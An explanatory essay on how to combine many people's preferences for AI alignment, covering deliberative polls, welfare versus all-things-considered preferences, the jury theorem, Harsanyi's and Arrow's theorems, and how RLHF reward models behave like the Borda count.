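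Meta's two forums were much bigger. The 2022 forum, on safety and governance in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 forum, on chatbots, had 1,545 participants in four countries, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed both and reports how often people chose "no opinion", which bears on the problem of non-attitudes. In 2023 the rate fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and from 8.3% to 8.2% among controls. In 2022 it fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants and from 9.4% to 7.6% among controls. So deliberation seems to help some people form an opinion, although a few may have found it awkward to admit they had none after hours of discussion.

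### Do people change places?

Most research on deliberative polls looks at totals, such as the share of people who support a proposal before and after deliberation. In *A different take on the deliberative poll*, Sturgis, Roberts and Allum (2005) criticize this research for neglecting other signs of a well-formed opinion, such as whether a person's attitudes are consistent with one another. Goyal and colleagues also look beyond totals, asking whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom.

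Suppose the average rating of a proposal rises from 4 to 6 out of 10. Everyone may have moved up by two points, so that the most sceptical people are still the most sceptical. Or former sceptics may have become supporters while some supporters developed doubts. Goyal and colleagues distinguish these cases with Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, which compares every possible pair of people:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

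$\tau$ is 1 if everyone moves by the same amount, and about 0 if the second set of ratings is unrelated to the first.

In the 2022 forum, the median $\tau$ across 71 questions was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls. In 2023, across 44 questions, it was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls. Participants had the lower value on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023. Goyal and colleagues see this reordering as a possible sign that people were engaging with the arguments and not just drifting towards the average.

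But the difference is also small. A $\tau$ of 0.296 means that about 65% of pairs kept their order, and a $\tau$ of 0.248 means that about 62% did. So controls, who answered the same questions twice without reading or discussing anything, reordered almost as many pairs as the treatment group, as Converse would probably have expected.

The extra reordering among participants is also ambiguous. People may have reconsidered their views, or the discussion may have confused them. Some may have guessed in the first survey and formed a real opinion only by the second, in which case their two answers would bear little relation to each other. A third survey some months later would help distinguish these possibilities, since real opinions should be more stable than answers that come from guessing or confusion.

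Deliberation didn't reliably bring people closer together, either. Disagreement fell on nearly every question among the controls, but among participants in 2022 it rose on 28 questions and fell on 43. In 2023 it rose on only 4 of the 44 questions. A designer therefore can't count on informing people to produce a consensus for an AI to follow.

### Learning or conforming

Participants may change their answers because others in their group seem to expect it. *Considered Opinions* examined this possibility in the British poll by assessing how far learning and the small groups each explained the changes. Goyal and colleagues could study the group discussions more closely because they could match transcripts to surveys from a 2021 event held with 38 American colleges and universities. Its 617 participants discussed political reform, climate and the economy in 116 groups. A language model rated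 6,232 of their statements by whether they supported the proposal, how well the speaker justified the point, and how new the point was.

The more support a group voiced for a proposal, the more its members moved towards it. Each extra point of voiced support, on a scale from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour), went with a rise of 1.6 points in the group's average opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10. About 28% of a group's members typically said nothing about a given proposal, and among them the rise was 1.19 points. So the result isn't just people repeating in the survey what they had argued aloud.

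The link between support in the discussion and changes in opinion could still reflect either persuasion or conformity. The changes associated with support were larger when speakers justified their points more, which Goyal and colleagues take as a sign that people responded to good reasons. But the language model measured justification by whether a statement contained examples or anecdotes, so a misleading story about a friend would score well. New points seemed to make no difference, which is odd if people changed their minds because they were learning. Perhaps the briefing material had already told them most of what was relevant. The study can't determine whether persuasion or conformity explains the link, because this event had no control group and the briefing may have changed people's minds before they said anything.

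Which discussion group people join matters more for their individual preferences than for the overall result. Suppose a resident of the town reads the same briefing in either case, but would support the closure after talking in one group and oppose it after talking in another. Her considered preference depends partly on her group, and it is hard to say which version is closer to her informed preference. When organisers assign people at random to a hundred groups, many of these effects cancel out in the total. They don't cancel out if all the groups push opinion in the same direction, for instance because few people want to defend an unpopular opinion in front of strangers.

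### Who writes the briefing

An error in the briefing material reaches every group, so adding more groups doesn't correct it. In the town, a briefing that mentioned the ban on vans but not the depot for cargo bikes would turn the majority against the closure. If the briefing mentioned both, the majority would stay in favour. Both versions could be accurate and give equal space to the two sides.

Organisers usually try to prevent this by asking people with opposing views to check the material. That should catch slanted wording and obvious omissions, but it protects less against a sponsor who chooses convenient questions. Companies have paid close attention to deliberation about AI. Meta, for example, helped to organise forums about the kind of product it sells. The Living Library's *Big tech driven deliberative projects* describes a paper by Malkin and Alnemr on who commissions such projects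 and what the projects are allowed to cover.

The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 raises a similar question. In it, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford FSI reports that participants were open to higher-risk uses of agents if there were safeguards. That view seems sensible, but how many people hold it presumably depends on how effective the briefing made the safeguards sound, and experts disagree about how well they would work. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* accepts that the claim to represent what the public would think under good conditions must be "continually interrogated".

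### Comparing the two methods

Statistical simulations may attribute the effects of personality to knowledge, while the results of deliberative polls depend on the organisers and the groups. Neither method has the other's main weakness, so agreement between them would be reassuring. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied both to the same respondents and found broadly similar results. Political awareness strongly affected what individuals said they wanted on a range of prominent issues. The effects on different people mostly cancelled out, so overall opinion usually moved only modestly, but it moved substantially on a significant minority of issues.

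Small changes in a total can hide large changes among individuals. If 30 residents switch from supporting the closure to opposing it and 26 switch the other way, more than half the town has changed its mind, but the total has moved by only 4 points. Page and Shapiro were partly right, since in many cases a survey of an ill-informed public gives roughly the result that an informed public would. The majority-approval rule would usually produce the same position after people had learned more. It would go wrong on issues where the total moves a lot, and on close ones, where a shift of 4 points could change which side has the majority.

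A utilitarian sum depends more on who switches than a head count does. Suppose the 30 residents who turn against the closure run shops on the street, and the 26 who come to support it only visit at weekends. The shopkeepers have more at stake, so the sum could fall sharply even though the head count hardly changes. Neither method measures these stakes. A rating from 0 to 10 records how much someone agrees with a proposal, not how much she would gain or lose from it.

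The methods also provide different kinds of evidence about informed preferences. A simulation predicts that 27 of the 45 less-informed tenants would support the closure if they knew more, but it can't identify which 27, or what would persuade the others. A deliberative poll records the considered preferences of particular people, and researchers can ask them for their reasons. But nobody outside the sample has formed these preferences, so treating them as the whole town's means assuming that other residents would have reacted the same way.

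Many political theorists want more than either method can provide. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes Jane Mansbridge's definition of people's interests as the preferences they would have with perfect information, including the hindsight they would gain from living out the consequences of each choice. Participants in a deliberative poll can read about those consequences and question experts, but they haven't lived with them. The resident who looks forward to café tables under her window might read that cafés are noisy, believe it, and still expect to enjoy them. She would learn more from a six-month trial closure.

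## Is an opinion about policy a preference at all?

The surveyor asked the town's residents whether to close the main street to cars, but not how a closure would affect their own lives, which is the information the utilitarian formula requires. A resident who drives along the street every day may approve of the closure because she thinks it would be good for the town, even though it would add ten minutes to her journey. The surveyor records a yes, but the closure would count as a loss for her in a sum of how well people's lives go.

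Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preference. A welfare preference concerns only how outcomes affect one's own welfare. An all-things-considered preference is about what would be best overall, including moral and social considerations. An elicited preference is whatever a particular technique gets people to express, which may be either of these or something else. The driver has a welfare preference against the closure and an all-things-considered preference for it, and the survey elicited only the latter.

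In their example, developers ask users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up these answers is a reasonable way to find out what would please users in the short run, but a poor way to decide whether the model ought to write such stories. The question was only about enjoyment, not about the law or the claims of the copyright holders, who may not be among the users.

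People who compare answers for RLHF often judge whether a text is good of its kind, for instance whether it is helpful or harmless. These judgements are only distantly related to anyone's welfare. If most raters don't notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their majority judgement will almost certainly cause harm, even if it reflects that judgement accurately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that elicited preferences are information about what we care about, but are usually not what we care about in themselves.

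### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff made a similar distinction in 1981, in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, between what he wants for himself as a consumer and what he supports as a citizen because he thinks it is right for the community. He speeds, but he wants the police to enforce the speed limit. He loves his car and hates the bus, but he votes for candidates who promise to tax petrol to pay for public transport.

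Sagoff objected to economists who treat a citizen's view as one more consumer want and ask how much people would pay for it. A want is only a fact about the person who has it, whereas a judgement claims to be true and should be assessed by the reasons for it. He described a conference in Lewiston, New York, where the government had buried radioactive waste. Parents there were terrified because some local children had leukaemia. One speaker suggested that, if the townspeople knew the science and could decide in a free market, they would choose to live near the site. The parents wanted to know whether they were in danger and what could justify it, and an estimate of what they would pay to avoid the risk answered neither question.

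Sagoff's *The Economy of the Earth* calls this confusion a category mistake. According to Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, Sagoff compares it to deciding a trial by asking the jurors, before they hear any evidence, which verdict they would prefer. Keat thinks the charge is correct for some opinions but not others. Someone who values a clean river because she enjoys looking at it is talking about her own life. She may refuse to put a price on it, as she would refuse to price a friendship, but that problem is separate from the category mistake. Someone who says that polluting the river is wrong is making a claim that doesn't depend on whether she ever sees it.

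Utilitarians can reply that people who think something is right usually also want it to happen. Harsanyi stressed that people want certain things to be true of the world. Chang (2000) reports in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell would count people's "tastes for fairness" along with their other tastes. This seems right for someone who has spent ten years campaigning for a car-free town centre. Her life will go worse by her own standards if the campaign fails, and a measure of welfare that ignored this would be inaccurate.

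But the campaigner wants the street closed because she believes closing it is right, and she would stop wanting it if she found out she was mistaken. She didn't offer her disappointment as a reason. If she is mistaken, closing the street to satisfy her does what she asked without achieving what she wanted, which was the right policy.

Chang also worries that a utilitarian who counts such wants becomes partly a "political pollster", whose policies depend on how many people hold a belief and how strongly, even if the belief is baseless. Chang sees no contradiction in this, since a utilitarian can think a theory is false and still count the wants of the people who believe it. But the utilitarian may then have to make some people's lives worse to put into practice a theory she is trying to talk everyone out of.

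### Preferences about how other people live

Suppose 22 of the 60 supporters never use the main street. They expect no personal benefit from the closure and only want other people to drive less. The other 38 supporters want to walk or sit in the street, and the 40 opponents want to drive there. Without the 22, the closure loses 38 to 40.

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, would have left opinions about policy out. He distinguished a personal preference, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from an external preference, about what other people get or how they live. His example was a law school that excluded Black applicants. A white applicant might support this because it improves his own chances (a personal preference), because he despises Black people (an external one), or quite possibly for both reasons.

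Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. Suppose a resident, Ben, would enjoy strolling down a street without cars, and ten of the 22 support the closure because they want people like Ben to have that pleasure. Ben's interest then counts eleven times, once through his own answer and ten times through theirs, while the interest of a driver whom nobody cares about counts once. The result depends partly on whom others like and whose way of life they respect, and Dworkin thought this corrupted the equality that makes utilitarianism attractive.

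The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences is undercounting. Each of the ten gave one answer, and Dworkin's rule counts none of those answers. Chang agrees that "double counting" begs the question, since counting external preferences is double counting only if they shouldn't count at all. Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase only to summarise his argument.

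Dworkin and Hart seem to be counting different things. If the survey gives people a say, Hart is right that the ten lose theirs. If it measures how much people would gain, Ben's stroll is worth the same however many people wish him well, unless they would gain something from it too, as his mother might.

This suggests a simpler reason to leave out the 22: the closure wouldn't make their lives go better. Their wish is like the passing wish that a stranger on a train will do well, which Heathwood thought a theory of welfare probably shouldn't count. A utilitarian sum with accurate numbers would give most of the 22 a weight near zero and the campaigner more. A head count weights everyone equally, so it needs a rule about whose answers to drop.

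The rule also has to apply to both sides. If three of the 40 opponents never use the street either, and object only because they think people should be free to drive where they like, the closure wins after all, by 38 to 37. A surveyor who asked only "Do you approve?" can't tell which answers to remove. Dworkin saw the same difficulty with elections, because you can't tell from a vote which part of a preference is personal. He proposed protecting certain liberties with rights that no majority can override.

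### Laundering preferences

Some external preferences are much worse than a wish for less traffic. Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that they find even the knowledge of a small minority's presence "very disagreeable". A utilitarian might then favour removing the minority. Hare replied that no real prejudice is strong enough to outweigh the suffering of its victims. Chang points out that enough bigots could outweigh it together, even if each one's prejudice is weak. If each bigot would gain 1 from the removal and each victim would lose 10,000, the total gain exceeds the total loss once there are more than 10,000 bigots for every victim. Counting bigotry at a tenth of its strength would only raise the threshold to 100,000.

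In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi avoided this result by excluding preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even when they are a person's "true" preferences. He argued that utilitarians care about satisfying other people's preferences out of general goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi therefore excluded only the hostile part of the spiteful person's personality from the moral community.

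This excludes far less than Dworkin's rule. Suppose that five of the 22 resent drivers and want them inconvenienced, while the others are worried about the climate. Dropping only those five leaves the closure ahead by 55 to 40. According to Chang, Harsanyi later accepted excluding all external preferences, which would reverse the result.

The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this kind of exclusion laundering. In the chapter *Laundering preferences*, he tries to show that we can justify much of it by appealing to other things that people want. Besides correcting choices that misrepresent what a person prefers, he gives four reasons:

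- People may agree to ignore one another's meddlesome preferences. A resident who dislikes her neighbour's car might give up that complaint if he gives up his about her music.
- People sometimes have preferences that they wish they didn't have, such as a resentment of drivers that they are ashamed of.
- Some preferences imply others. A sadist enjoys humiliating people more than kicking dogs because people have a dignity that dogs lack. So he implicitly wants society to recognise that dignity, and public policy should respect it.
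- The reason for adding up preferences may rule some of them out, as Harsanyi argued about sympathy.

But the worst cases get through most of these filters. A large majority has little to gain from a pact of mutual tolerance with a tiny minority. A bigot may be proud of his bigotry. The argument about sadists is ingenious, but a sadist could want society to respect everyone except his victims. Harsanyi's argument does work, but only because it relies on a moral standard, goodwill towards everyone, that isn't found in the bigots' own preferences. Goodin himself allows that we may eventually have to fall back on ideals that don't come from preferences. Harsanyi regretted that nobody had a clear criterion for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones.

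Chang thinks the standard can at least come from within utilitarianism. If the point of the theory is to show everyone equal concern, it makes sense to ignore preferences that deny equal concern to others. But utilitarians have also defended their theory by asking what self-interested people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Such people would have no obvious reason to exclude any kind of satisfaction, since they might turn out to be the ones enjoying it. So whether to launder preferences depends on which argument for utilitarianism one accepts. We can't settle that by surveying preferences, so an AI designer who filters the public's answers is making a moral choice of her own.

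### Can a majority be evidence of what is right?

Excluding external preferences may also leave very little of a political survey. Goodin argues that voters launder their own preferences by expressing their views about the public good and suppressing their selfish preferences. A single vote almost never decides an election, so self-interest gives people hardly any reason to vote, but they may still find it worthwhile to take a stand. Anthropologists found that people in Thai villages often said they would vote one way on public works, then voted another way after meetings in which the community's needs became more important to them. American voters seem to reward governments for the state of the national economy rather than for improvements in their own finances. Answering a survey has even less effect on policy than voting does, so many survey answers are probably also judgements about the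 public good.

If so, a majority might be evidence that the judgement is correct. Dworkin was unimpressed by majorities. As Waldron, in *A Majority in the Lifeboat*, describes his view, the fact that an option has more supporters doesn't guarantee that it is right. But evidence can be useful without being a guarantee, and Condorcet's argument about large majorities, known as the jury theorem, shows when a majority is very good evidence. If each of $n$ voters (an odd number) independently picks the correct one of two options with probability $p$, the probability that the majority is right is

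$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With $p = 0.55$, a majority of three voters is right only 57% of the time, compared with the 84% given earlier for 101 voters. On average, about 56 of the 101 voters choose correctly, with a standard deviation of about 5. A majority needs 51 votes, so the majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls at least one standard deviation below the average, which happens about 16% of the time.

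The effect shows up in real data. In *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, Miller (1996) examined 127 multiple-choice tests that he had given to his students. For each test, he scored the class's most popular answer to every question. Students got 62% of the questions right on average, while the most popular answers were right 87% of the time. The most popular answers beat the class average on every test, though the best student usually did slightly better.

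Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems. The question of whether closing the street would reduce accidents has a correct answer. The question of whether the town should put quiet before convenience may also have one, as Sagoff would say, but nobody has an answer key, as Miller did, to check how often voters get such questions right. If a common prejudice makes voters wrong more often than right, a majority will be even less reliable than a single voter. Keat adds that Sagoff's account makes it hard to say what would make an answer right. Sagoff relies on virtues such as tolerance and a willingness to listen, whereas a jury also has rules about what counts as evidence.

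The theorem also fails when voters share a source of error. Suppose that 101 voters are deciding whether the closure would reduce accidents, and they all rely on the same traffic study. Such a study is sound four times out of five, and each voter is then right 60% of the time. When the study is misleading, each voter is right 35% of the time. The average is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 35% = 55%, the same as before. But the majority is right about 98% of the time when the study is sound and almost never when it isn't, or about 78% overall. With 1,001 voters this rises to 80%, far below the 99.9% for independent voters, and adding more voters can't raise it further.

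The voters in this example can all make the same mistake without talking to one another, because they can read the same study. Miller's students had the same problem on a smaller scale. Some of his questions included an attractive wrong answer, and each new class fell for it when he reused them.

Miller also has a version of the theorem for people whose interests conflict. Here a vote is "correct" if it is the one that the voter would cast if fully informed. The side with more people behind it will then probably win, unless the smaller group is much better at recognising its own interests. The condition for a large electorate is

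$$\frac{\text{size of larger group}}{\text{size of smaller group}} > \frac{p_{\text{smaller}} - 0.5}{p_{\text{larger}} - 0.5}$$

In the earlier example where the better-informed owners outvoted the tenants, 55% of the tenants and 80% of the owners chose the side that suited them. The ratio of tenants to owners was 60/40 = 1.5. For the tenants to win, it had to be more than 0.30/0.05 = 6, which is the owners' margin above 50% divided by the tenants' margin.

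So a head count can be evidence about what is right if everyone reports a judgement, and about what suits most people if everyone reports an interest. The main street survey mixed the two. The 22 who want others to drive less may have thought hard about traffic and be right about it. If so, their answers are some of the best evidence in the survey about what the town should do, but even then they aren't evidence about who would enjoy the street. The surveyor could have asked each resident what the town should do and, separately, whether they would enjoy the street, but she can't separate the answers afterwards if she only wrote down "approve".

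## How should many people's preferences be combined?

Suppose the surveyor goes back and asks each resident only how a closure would affect their own life. Of the 100, 60 say they would gain and 40 say they would lose. The majority-approval rule closes the street, however much is at stake on either side. If each of the 60 would gain 1 and each of the 40 would lose 3, total satisfaction changes by

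$$60 \times 1 - 40 \times 3 = -60$$

Weighting votes by stakes, as Tännsjö suggested, would give the right result here, but someone would first have to find out that the numbers are 1 and 3.

### Comparing one person's loss with another's

A researcher can use gambles to compare the strengths of one person's preferences. Omar, who drives to the main street, would most like free parking there and least like a closure, with the present arrangement in between. Suppose he is indifferent between keeping the present arrangement and taking a gamble with a 75% chance of free parking and a 25% chance of closure. If closure is 0 on his scale and free parking is 1, the present arrangement is 0.75. He would therefore lose three times as much from a closure as he would gain from free parking.

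That ratio is a fact about Omar's preferences, but the scale from 0 to 1 is arbitrary. A scale from 0 to 100 would fit his choices equally well, so we can't tell from his choices whether he would lose more than his neighbour would gain. Econlib describes this objection, which economists took up in the 1930s. It also describes a second objection, that people's states of mind are private and some people may feel things more keenly than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who concluded that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning".

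This seems too strong. Anyone who gives up a bus seat to a man on crutches assumes that standing would be worse for him than for them. Amartya Sen argued that a planner may be justified in using comparable measures of welfare as well as people's rankings, and the comparisons often don't have to be precise. In the town, keeping the street open is better if each opponent would lose more than 1.5 times what each supporter would gain.

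A machine needs some rule for making these comparisons. One convention sets everyone's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. But when the only options are "open" and "closed", this gives everyone the same stake, so the utilitarian sum is again a head count of 60 to 40.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Even with comparable utilities, one might ask why anyone should add them up. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived addition from conditions that mention neither sums nor happiness. They concern prospects, which are options with uncertain outcomes:

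- Each person's preferences among prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- So do the preferences of society, meaning whoever chooses on everyone's behalf.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society is too, and if everyone prefers one of them, society prefers it.

*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states the axioms in plain words. One is transitivity: someone who ranks the bus no lower than the car, and the car no lower than the train, must rank the bus no lower than the train. Another is independence, which requires that mixing the same chance of some third prospect into two others doesn't change which of them is better. From these conditions it follows that society ranks prospects by a weighted sum,

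$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x)$$

where $u_i(x)$ is person $i$'s expected utility from prospect $x$ and $w_i$ is that person's weight. No weight is negative, and at least one is positive.

A small example shows why utilities are added. Option X gives one resident a utility of 10 and another 0, option Y gives them 0 and 10, and option Z gives them 5 each. A coin toss between X and Y gives each resident an expected utility of 5. Both are therefore indifferent between the coin toss and Z, and society must be indifferent as well. A society that follows expected utility theory values the coin toss at the average of its values for X and Y, so its value for Z must be halfway between them. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, and only a weighted sum satisfies all these conditions.

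People who care about equality may object to adding utilities. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) mention a rival rule called Nash welfare, which multiplies them. Suppose one answer gives two people 2 each and another gives them 3 and 1. The sums are equal, but the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare favours the even split. In the coin-toss case, the products are 0 for X, 0 for Y and 25 for Z. Someone who multiplies must either rate Z above the coin toss, though neither resident prefers it, or rate the coin toss above both of its possible outcomes. An egalitarian could reasonably rate Z above the coin toss, because the toss will leave one resident with nothing, and that may be worse even if neither minded the risk.

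The theorem does not determine the weights. With equal weights, the closure scores −60. If each opponent has a weight of one third, it scores 60 − 40 = 20, and the resulting ranking also satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. The conditions even allow one resident to have all the weight. Tripling the units of a person's utility has the same effect as tripling that person's weight, so "count everyone equally" means nothing until someone fixes the units. Harsanyi thought the weights could have an objective basis given enough factual information about the people concerned, and would otherwise depend on value judgements.

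Harsanyi had also sketched a second argument in 1953, which *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018) calls the Impartial Observer Theorem. The observer chooses as if he had an equal chance of being anyone in society. In the town, his expected gain from the closure would be 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so he would reject it. But the observer can calculate this only if he can already compare a supporter's gain with an opponent's loss.

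### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem also depends on everyone having the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is. Suppose a new road will bring trade to one of two shops and take it from the other. The winner gains 10 and the loser loses 15. Each shopkeeper thinks it 90% likely that their own shop will win, so each expects

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 15 = 7.5$$

Both want the road, and by Harsanyi's third condition society should want it too. Yet the pair is certain to lose 5 between them.

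The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he imagines a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some hope that foreign goods and customs will replace the old way of life. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. The two groups disagree about what will happen and about what would be good, and the disagreements cancel out. Mongin argues that their agreement is no reason to build the bridge, though it is no reason against building it either. In the shopkeepers' case there is a reason against, because the loss of 5 doesn't depend on whose forecast is right.

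Mongin shows that, on the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, two people who differ in their probabilities and disagree about which of two outcomes is better will agree spuriously about infinitely many options. He also describes an impossibility theorem, which says that if society must be rational in the same sense as its members and follow their unanimous preferences, then under some technical conditions it has to copy one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. With a stricter unanimity condition, no rule works.

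The philosopher John Broome, quoted on the page *Pareto principle*, called the unanimity condition "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it connects people's preferences with the general good. He thought one should either connect preferences with what ought to come about, as democrats do, or connect each person's good with the general good. Preference utilitarians identify a person's good with her preferences, so they can't easily separate the two. But they can do something similar by having a planner ask the shopkeepers only what winning and losing would be worth to them, and take the probabilities from the best available forecast. If the forecast is 50–50, each shopkeeper's expected loss is 2.5 and there is no longer a case for the road. The planner would then be treating the shopkeepers' optimism as a mistake about means, like the 25 residents' mistake about the vans.

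Averaging people's beliefs can fail even when everyone reasons perfectly, as an example from Mongin shows. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black, look at it privately and put it back. If both draw white, each thinks the other probably drew black, so each says there is a 10% chance that the colours match. The average is also 10%. Yet anyone who hears both answers, including the two people themselves, can work out that the colours certainly match, because a person who had drawn black would have said 90%. Discussion can therefore combine private information that is lost when separate survey answers are averaged.

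### How RLHF combines disagreements

RLHF developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's choices between pairs of answers, rather than collecting utilities or probabilities. The reward model receives no information about who made each choice, and it can give each answer only one score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when people disagree, these scores rank the answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count.

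With three options, each voter's ballot gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to their second choice and 0 to their last. Suppose that 60 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, even though A beats both B and C by 60 to 40 in head-to-head votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of insensitivity to majorities among the problems that alignment methods inherit from voting.

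RLHF gives the same order. If developers ask about all pairs equally often and people always choose the answer they prefer, B wins 70% of its comparisons on average, A wins 60% and C wins 20%. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its observed one, because otherwise a different score would fit better. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as the win rates. With $\beta = 1$, the best fit puts B about 0.31 points above A. The reward model then predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, when only 40% would.

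If the developers drop C, A wins by 60 to 40. C might just be a clumsier paraphrase of B, in which case A, the majority's favourite, loses because B, the minority's favourite, appeared twice. Halpern and colleagues think this problem arises naturally with language models, which readily generate many versions of the same answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others. It works, but the developers have to decide which answers count as similar.

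Other details of the procedure also change the winner. Developers often take a majority vote on each pair and train on the result as if it were unanimous. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the procedure into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. A beats two rivals and B beats one, so A wins.

Raters can also change the outcome by lying. If 21 of the 60 people who prefer A pretend to rank C above B, B falls to 119 points and A wins with 120. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters an incentive to misreport. One way to remove the incentive is to pick a person at random and follow their ranking. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this procedure as its main example of a rule that rewards honesty. Here, the procedure would choose A 60% of the time and B 40%.

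Real reward models have a further weakness. The proof assumes that each answer can have any score, whereas a real model's scores all depend on the same parameters, so raising one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and others on a simple type of reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Such a model can score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, which violates Harsanyi's third condition.

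### Is Borda's choice wrong?

Whether B is a bad choice depends on how strongly people prefer each answer. Suppose the 60 value A, B and C at 10, 9 and 8, while the 40 value them at 0, 10 and 9. A's total is 600 and B's is 940, so Borda's choice of B is better than the majority's choice of A. Now suppose the 60 value them at 10, 1 and 0, and the 40 at 8, 10 and 9. A's total is 920 and B's is 460, so A is better. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a developer who sees only which answers people prefer can't tell the two populations apart.

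Borda tends to pick answers that most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues note the common criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. It also underweights the strong preferences of small groups. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to give college application advice. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80 of 100 users each lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant and the other 20 each gain 20, mentioning it adds 400 − 80 = 320 units in total, yet answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons with answers that don't.

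Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options correctly by average utility from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. They add that ignoring extreme preferences is sometimes good, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

### Arrow's theorem

Under the Borda count, the choice between A and B depended on whether C was available. Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule based on people's rankings has this fault or another serious one. When there are at least three options and two people, no rule can do all of the following:

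- accept any combination of individual rankings
- always produce a complete and transitive ranking for society
- rank one option above another whenever everyone does
- rank any two options only by how people rank those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives)
- avoid having a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

Majority voting on pairs satisfies independence but can produce a circular ranking, as Baum's example of A, B and C showed. Borda avoids circular rankings but violates independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* concludes that the trouble lies in the idea of combining many individual preferences into one, rather than in particular voting methods.

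Information about the intensity of preferences allows a weaker independence condition. Arrow's version requires the same collective ranking of A and B for any two populations whose members rank A and B in the same way. A utilitarian sum violates this condition, since it ranks B higher in the first population above and A higher in the second. But it keeps what seems attractive about independence, because its ranking of A and B depends only on how much people value those two options, so removing C doesn't change it. The sum also satisfies Arrow's other conditions.

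Using the intensity of people's preferences to avoid Arrow's impossibility result requires utilities that can be compared between people. Sen showed in 1970 that the result still holds if each person's intensities can be measured but not compared with anyone else's. Setting everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1 doesn't solve the problem. If C is someone's worst option, dropping it stretches that person's scale and can reverse the group's ranking of A and B. Roberts adds in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006) that even with comparable utilities, workable rules have to ignore a range of questions about how welfare is distributed.

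### How much satisfaction do comparisons lose?

People don't always choose the answer they prefer, and their inconsistency can reveal something about how strong their preferences are. In the RLHF formula, a person chooses nearly at random between options that are about equally good for them and very consistently when the difference is large. In the town example with $\beta = 1$, a supporter who would gain 1 chooses "close" 73% of the time, and an opponent who would lose 3 chooses it 5% of the time. "Close" gets about 46% of the choices and loses, as it should. With $\beta = 5$, people answer more reliably, which hides the opponents' larger stakes. Supporters choose "close" over 99% of the time, and it wins with almost 60% of the choices.

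This depends on the formula being true of individuals. Zaller and Feldman's account of surveys gives it some support, since people with mixed considerations answer less consistently. But a person who only slightly prefers tea to coffee can still choose tea every morning.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, accept the formula and ask how much satisfaction a training method can lose by working from comparisons. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the ratio

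$$\frac{\text{highest achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the trained model delivers}}$$

for the population where the ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method never loses anything. They prove that when each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

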